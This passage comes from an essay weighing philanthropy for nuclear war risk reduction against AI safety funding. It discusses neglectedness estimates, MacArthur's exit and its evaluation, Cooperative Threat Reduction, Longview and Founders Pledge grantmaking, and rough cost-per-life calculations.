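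With Toby Ord's ratio of about 100 to one, AI safety would still rank above nuclear work for someone concerned with existential risk, but by a factor of less than two, or between five and six on the 2025 totals. These inputs aren't accurate enough to support a firm ranking on such small margins. A donor who cares mainly about people alive now, and who doubts that AI is 60 times as dangerous to them, would have good reason to choose nuclear work. But with Grilo's ratio of 1.7 million, no plausible difference in funding would change the ranking for someone who cares only about extinction.

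### Counting government money

Grilo's main objection was that Todd should not focus on philanthropy. 80,000 Hours had estimated that the world spends $1 billion to $10 billion a year on reducing nuclear risk. Grilo treated those figures as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, and calculated a mean of $4.04 billion. Philanthropy accounts for $47 million, so total spending would fall by only 1.16% if every nuclear donor quit. MacArthur's $15 million was less than 0.4% of the total.

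This greatly changes the earlier calculation. If nuclear risk already receives $4 billion a year and AI safety $1.8 billion, nuclear risk is less neglected than AI safety, and Ord's ratio would favor AI safety by more than 200 to one. But that compares all nuclear spending with only the philanthropic part of AI safety spending. A fair total would include what AI companies and governments spend on safety, and it is hard to separate safety work from ordinary product development. Grilo himself noted that funding levels depend on fairly arbitrary boundaries around each field.

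Todd replied that private money matters separately because only philanthropists can fund some work, such as lobbying or policy proposals that should not come from a particular national government. Toma similarly argued that donors can act as a check on governments, whose narrow security interests may conflict with those of humanity as a whole. A defense ministry is unlikely to pay outsiders to challenge its war plans, so its billions in spending do not make up for the loss of a foundation that funded such work.

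Grilo replied that the weight a fall in private money deserves still depends on how much good private money does compared with government money. He also objected to discounting spending because it seems ineffective, since people assess neglectedness in order to estimate effectiveness. His objection does not apply to money for warheads, which has a different purpose from money for preventing war, at least for anyone who doubts that better weapons make deterrence safer. Spending to prevent proliferation is harder to exclude, because Robichaud accepts that it reduces some of the risk.

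A donor considering an unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts, for example, needs to know how much money such dialogues already get and whether governments would pay for more. Neither side's total is enough to determine this. Private totals are a better guide than the $4 billion, but they still combine many kinds of work.

### Counting past and future money

A commenter on Todd's post, writing as tlevin, argued that annual budgets leave out decades of earlier effort. Preventing nuclear war was a top global priority throughout the Cold War, and the world still has the institutions, research and policies from that effort. If the best ideas have already been funded, the next dollar will probably achieve less than the annual figures suggest.

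Todd agreed that people often overlook this. He thought biosecurity and climate change also had large accumulated resources, and he called this a significant reason to favor AI safety, a much newer field. But accumulated expertise can be lost. Toma expected MacArthur's exit to cause a "potentially irreversible" brain drain. If it did, some past spending no longer benefits the field.

AI safety's advantage as a young field has shrunk since that exchange, at least in private funding. Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments for 2024 through 2026 should exceed $1.5 billion, which is what nuclear philanthropy would receive in 30 years at $50 million a year. The nuclear field still has a much longer history of government and academic work, and money spent quickly may achieve less than the same amount spent over decades.

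Todd mentioned in passing that people also overlook future resources, and counting these now strengthens the case for nuclear work. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post from Coefficient Giving, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years. It says too few people are available to find and check projects, so money often goes unspent for another year. One commenter doubted this and named five AI safety organizations that could each use another $10 million. The reply was that some groups could put more money to good use, but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard, while others were waiting for staff to review them. A small donor who knows the field could therefore still find AI safety projects worth funding, but larger donors may well fund the best of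 them within a year or two. No comparable funding is on the way for the nuclear projects that the consortium turned down.

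## Whether philanthropy can reduce the risk

A shortage of money is a reason to give only if more money would make nuclear war less likely or less deadly. Robichaud thinks it would, largely because so few people decide nuclear policy. In his 2020 talk, he said that a US president could adopt a no-first-use policy alone, and that a few dozen people make nuclear decisions in Washington and even fewer do in some other countries.

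A small circle also makes gains easy to lose. Robichaud told Hear This Idea that unofficial talks between American and Iranian experts had helped show what a nuclear deal might look like. Governments reached a deal in 2015, but President Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2018.

### How Cooperative Threat Reduction began

Robichaud's best evidence that philanthropy can work is the Cooperative Threat Reduction program, through which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons after the Cold War. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar sponsored the 1991 law that created it, so people often call it Nunn-Lugar.

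In the account Robichaud gave Hear This Idea, the program grew out of conversations between scientists. In the 1980s, once Mikhail Gorbachev allowed it, foundations paid for American and Soviet scientists to meet and discuss arms control. Over several years they came to trust one another. As the Soviet Union fell apart, the Soviet scientists warned that guards and weapons experts were not being paid and that no money was left to control the uranium and plutonium used in bombs. Thieves might take the material, or the experts might go to work for North Korea, Iraq or Iran. The US government had not yet recognized the problem, and the directors of the Soviet laboratories would not have let the CIA in.

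Foundations then paid for studies and small pilot projects to show what could be done. Carnegie supported the work at Harvard that produced the idea of Cooperative Threat Reduction, according to Rohlfing. Congress provided the much larger sums needed to carry it out. American money paid to replace gates, install modern systems for tracking nuclear material and keep scientists employed. Rohlfing credits the program with dismantling more than 13,000 warheads and almost 1,500 missiles. Robichaud said that some parts worked much better than others, but that few scientists took their skills abroad and only minor thefts of material were discovered.

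Neither is a neutral witness. Robichaud was working for Carnegie when he gave the 2020 talk, and Nunn co-founded the organization that Rohlfing leads. Robichaud thinks the program probably would not have happened without the foundations. But the collapse of a nuclear superpower would have worried officials in Washington sooner or later, so the foundations may only have brought the program forward. Even starting it a year or two earlier could have mattered a great deal while the guards were going unpaid.

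The circumstances were also unusual, because Moscow needed the money and was willing to let Americans in. No major nuclear power is in that position today. One success on this scale could justify many failed grants, but a donor can't infer from it how often to expect another.

### What grants pay for now

Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund supports research, unofficial diplomacy and training. The research is meant to produce detailed proposals that officials can use when a political opening comes. The diplomacy consists of Track 2 dialogues, in which nongovernmental experts from rival states meet, and Track 1.5 dialogues, in which officials join them. The training prepares people with technical skills for government jobs.

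Christian Ruhl of Founders Pledge estimated that one more US-China dialogue on strategic nuclear issues would cost only about $250,000 a year. He wrote in *AMA* (2023), a question session on the Effective Altruism Forum by Lizka and christian.r, that just one existed at the time. But the participants keep these talks secret, so it is hard to know what they achieve. Robichaud told Hear This Idea that unofficial talks had also helped with discussions of later arms treaties between the United States and Russia.

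Research on early warning is one of the more promising options, because it doesn't depend on a rival's agreement. Robichaud said the American system had grown as new equipment was added to old, and that nobody had designed the whole for reliability. He thought a little more money could make it much more reliable. Outside researchers could also study the weaknesses of Russian and Chinese systems, so that American forces can avoid actions that might trigger a false warning of attack.

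Longview Philanthropy lists two main priorities for 2026. One is how AI-enabled targeting, space systems and missile defenses affect deterrence. The other is competition between the major powers now that New START has expired, including what a future agreement might contain and how to persuade reluctant governments to negotiate. Founders Pledge has proposed a large project on deterrence among the United States, Russia and China, where forces large enough to deter one rival may not deter two acting together. The project might copy the approach that led to Cooperative Threat Reduction.

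### What became of the 2020 proposals

In a 2020 talk, Robichaud named three proposals that governments could easily adopt when circumstances changed. Only one was adopted. In February 2021, within weeks of President Biden taking office, the United States and Russia extended New START for five years. Robichaud had correctly said that the two presidents could do this "with the stroke of a pen". But the treaty already allowed for an extension, so this success is weak evidence for the value of preparing new ideas. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, the treaty expired in February 2026, and Longview says no successor is under negotiation.

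The Biden administration considered a no-first-use policy and rejected it in 2022. The United States, Russia and China have not announced a joint pledge not to launch cyberattacks on nuclear command and control. Founders Pledge also points out that experts disagree about whether no first use would make the world safer, a problem that better politics would not solve.

By 2021, Robichaud had given up on treaties as the main way to reduce nuclear risk. He joked in London that year that 60 US senators could not agree that apple pie tastes delicious. Ratifying a treaty takes two-thirds of the senators voting, which is 67, not 60, if all 100 vote. He hoped instead for technical solutions and confidence-building measures, which are steps that reassure a rival without a treaty. Rohlfing was more optimistic about near-term progress between governments.

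This record is consistent with the doubts about tractability that Robichaud himself raised in 2020. Ready-made proposals can shorten the delay once leaders want to act, but they do little to persuade leaders to act.

### What MacArthur's evaluators found

According to a comment on the post by Todd, a minority of the experts that the donor advisers SoGive consulted in 2020 said the MacArthur Foundation left the field because its grants were not working. The experts were not speaking for MacArthur, and SoGive did not check whether the foundation agreed.

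MacArthur had hired a consultancy, ORS Impact, to evaluate its program. According to the *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (2020), the foundation wanted the world to stop making highly enriched uranium and plutonium for weapons and to eliminate existing stocks. It hoped nuclear treaties and norms would be stable by 2025 and governments would negotiate an agreement on these materials by 2030. From October 2014 to June 2020, it made 228 grants worth $100.8 million.

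The evaluators found progress on short-term aims. Grantees had produced credible proposals, presented them to senior congressional staff and kept talks between rival states going. They had also contributed to several national decisions, including those to close a plutonium facility in South Carolina and to research running US Navy submarines on uranium unsuitable for bombs.

The gains from dialogue were mostly "palliative", meaning they softened a decline. ORS Impact saw no clear path from these gains to the goals for 2025 and 2030, and found it hard to connect the grants to the number of weapons or nuclear-armed states. Grantees had also struggled to influence top officials in the executive branch. This is a problem for Robichaud's argument about a few dozen key people, because grantees had the most trouble reaching the people who matter most to that argument. The evaluators mainly blamed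 the Trump administration's hostility to international agreements.

Robichaud said in London that the evaluators had found "significant, significant impact" and that the MacArthur Foundation had simply set itself an impossible goal. He was right about the goal. His description of the impact is close to the foundation's summary in *Nuclear Challenges*, but the evaluation's executive summary is more guarded.

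Ruhl argued, in a comment on Todd's post, that the evaluation covered only MacArthur's bet on nuclear materials and that the foundation left because of internal politics and changing priorities. He quoted the evaluators' warning against applying their findings to the wider field. Other evidence supports him on the reasons for leaving. MacArthur had always described the program as time-limited, and its programs on Nigeria, criminal justice and climate are ending too, according to Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur's Big Bets*. MacArthur also spent $30 million on 52 closing grants, some of which went to the dialogues and to research challenging deterrence theory, which it would hardly have funded if it thought this work was worthless.

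But the evaluation is more relevant to Longview's fund than Ruhl suggests. MacArthur's program included work on US-Russian relations, Congress, Iran, North Korea and American weapons policy. Its methods were policy research, dialogue and building the field's capacity, which are very close to what Longview supports now. The evaluators doubted that research and dialogue would lead to larger changes, because such changes need political will at the top of governments. A donor to Longview's fund has to take that doubt seriously, whatever MacArthur's reasons for leaving.

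Robichaud replies that a grant can be worthwhile even if it only slows a decline. During MacArthur's program, the United States left the Iran deal, the Open Skies Treaty and a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, and things might have gone worse without the grants. The evaluation can't rule this out. But a program that achieved nothing could be defended the same way, so a donor who accepts this defense still needs some other reason to think the grants worked, such as officials saying they would have made a different decision without them.

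### Whether AI and biosecurity are easier to influence

In 2020, Robichaud found the danger of nuclear weapons easier to explain to policymakers than the danger of AI, but most of that advantage has since disappeared. By 2026 the European Union had a law covering the most capable AI models, and American and British leaders were publicly debating how to manage AI's risks. They disagree about how much to regulate AI, just as officials who accept the nuclear danger disagree about what to do about it.

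Effective altruists also have better access to the people who build AI than to the people who control nuclear weapons. In the 2023 Forum discussion *Nuclear safety/security*, Jackson Wagner noted that researchers at the leading AI companies attend some of the same social events as effective altruists in the San Francisco area. Few effective altruists know anyone at US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, let alone in China's missile forces. Wagner ranked access in biosecurity between the two, because it is partly an academic field that outsiders can influence through papers and conferences.

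A lack of military contacts matters less for donors than for people choosing careers, because donors can rely on the contacts that established nuclear organizations have spent decades building. It is a better argument against the movement starting its own nuclear projects than against funding existing organizations.

Wagner's other objection, that it is often unclear which steps would help, is harder to answer. For example, scrapping America's land-based missiles might not make the country safer, because an enemy planning an attack would have to aim many warheads at their remote silos, and without the silos it might aim more of them at other targets. David Manheim added that experts broadly agree little can be done except at the margin. A Founders Pledge researcher replied that many good projects lacked funding. Both can be right, since a small reduction in a very large risk may still be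 worth funding.

Robichaud compares patient nuclear philanthropy with early AI safety funding but leaves out how quickly people in each field can learn from mistakes. AI safety researchers can test a method on a real model, although the results may not hold for more powerful systems. Nobody can test a theory of nuclear escalation that way. When a general objected that the Pentagon analyst Alain Enthoven had never served, Enthoven reportedly answered that neither of them had any experience of nuclear war. Patience is harder to justify in nuclear work because funders may wait longer and still not learn which ideas were good.

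Biosecurity has political problems too. Robichaud was dismayed in 2022 that even after a pandemic, Congress could not pass common-sense measures to prepare for the next one.

### Preparing for the first weapon to go off

Founders Pledge thinks some of the money should go to "right of boom" work, which deals with what happens after someone uses a nuclear weapon. This includes stopping a small nuclear war from growing, protecting civilians and feeding people if smoke ruins harvests. Founders Pledge reasons that most of the possible harm comes from the largest wars. Donors can't be confident that prevention will work, so they should also support measures that would help if it failed.

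Ruhl searched the field's grant records and found that at most one-thirtieth of the money went to work on limiting nuclear war. Part of the reason is ideological. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment told him that people on the left fear that studying limited nuclear war will justify new weapons, while people on the right fear looking like Dr. Strangelove. Founders Pledge gave $2.4 million over three years to a project on the subject led by Acton and Ankit Panda. One-thirtieth of the field's $47 million a year is about $1.6 million, so this grant, at $800,000 a year, raised annual spending on the subject by roughly half.

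Philanthropic money might help improve crisis hotlines. Ruhl told 80,000 Hours that the link between Washington and Moscow now works much like email over satellite and that, according to a public assessment from the 1990s, it was not built to survive a war. In 2001, after a US spy plane made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan, Chinese leaders did not respond when the US tried to reach them. Researchers could study why China doesn't answer and how to make the links more durable. Ruhl acknowledged that much of the information is secret and that he might be wrong about how fragile the links are.

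The main objection is that making nuclear war less terrible might make it more likely. The risk can be split into two factors:

chance of a large nuclear war = chance of first use × chance that first use escalates

A 10% cut in either the chance of first use or the chance of escalation cuts the chance of a large war by 10%. But if work that reduced the chance of escalation by 10% also made first use more than about 11% more likely, a large war would become more likely.

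Ruhl thinks this is unlikely, because leaders barely distinguish between 100 million deaths and 200 million, and hardly think about nuclear winter. This argument is good for food stockpiles but weaker for plans to keep a nuclear war limited, because Ruhl also suggested that a threat may be more credible if carrying it out would not destroy the country making it. A leader with a more credible threat may be more willing to use it in a crisis. Better hotlines carry less of this risk, since they help leaders stop a war without making it look winnable.

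Founders Pledge's approach and Robichaud's partly overlap. Robichaud reviewed the paper that set out Founders Pledge's strategy, and Longview's fund considers proposals on controlling escalation, ending wars and helping civilization withstand them. However, these rank below the fund's two main priorities, and the approaches still compete for money, since funds spent on shelters aren't available for dialogue.

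### What saving a life might cost

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the effect of the grants. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic nuclear war is 0.5% a year, such a war would kill 100 million people, and $50 million of work each year cuts that year's risk by 1% of its value. Then:

0.005 × 100,000,000 × 0.01 = 5,000 expected deaths averted a year

At $50 million, each costs $10,000. The table changes one assumption at a time.

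| Assumption changed | Expected deaths averted a year | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| The war kills 300 million people | 15,000 | about $3,300 |
| The yearly chance is 0.1% | 1,000 | $50,000 |
| The work cuts the risk by 5% | 25,000 | $2,000 |
| The work cuts the risk by 0.1% | 500 | $100,000 |

Vasco Grilo's comparisons assume that the best global health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save a life for about $5,000. On the original assumptions, nuclear work would match them if it cut the risk by 2%, but nobody knows whether it does. Robichaud suggested in London that MacArthur's grants over the previous ten years had perhaps reduced the risk by 1%, though he said this was hard to measure.

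Ruhl's estimate is more favorable. He calculated that doubling philanthropic spending from $32.1 million would save lives at $1,550 each, or about 20,700 lives in total, according to Grilo's comment on Todd's post. If nuclear war has a 0.5% yearly chance and would kill 100 million people, the extra spending would have to cut that year's risk by about 4% to save that many lives. This seems optimistic given MacArthur's experience, though the required reduction would be smaller if the death toll were higher or the benefit lasted several years.

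Estimates of this kind can vary enormously. The research group CEARCH first studied lobbying for the abolition of nuclear weapons and estimated that this was 40% as cost-effective as a GiveWell charity. Its later *Shallow report on nuclear war arsenal limitation* put lobbying for arsenal limits at about 5,000 times as cost-effective as a GiveWell charity. At the report's value for a life, that is less than a dollar per death averted. CEARCH had lowered its estimate of the benefits in between, but the result rose because the group judged limits far easier to achieve than abolition, given the many such treaties Moscow had already signed. With New START gone and no talks on a successor, that judgment now looks much too hopeful.

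Grilo accepted Ruhl's figure for the sake of comparison but objected that other causes are still more cost-effective. At $1,550 a life, nuclear work is about 3.2 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. Grilo estimates that campaigns to improve the lives of farmed chickens are 1,440 times as cost-effective as those charities, and so about 446 times as cost-effective as nuclear work. That comparison depends on how much weight a donor gives a chicken's suffering relative to a human life. For a donor who gives animals little or no weight, Ruhl's estimate would make nuclear work an excellent use of money, but it would not show that nuclear work is more cost-effective than AI safety or biosecurity.

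Ruhl doesn't claim that philanthropy reduces nuclear risk. In the 2023 question session, he called the $30 million needed to double the field a reasonable "hits-based bet", meaning that a few large successes could justify many failures. But he would not argue that nuclear security should receive more money than biosecurity or work on risks from transformative technologies such as AI.
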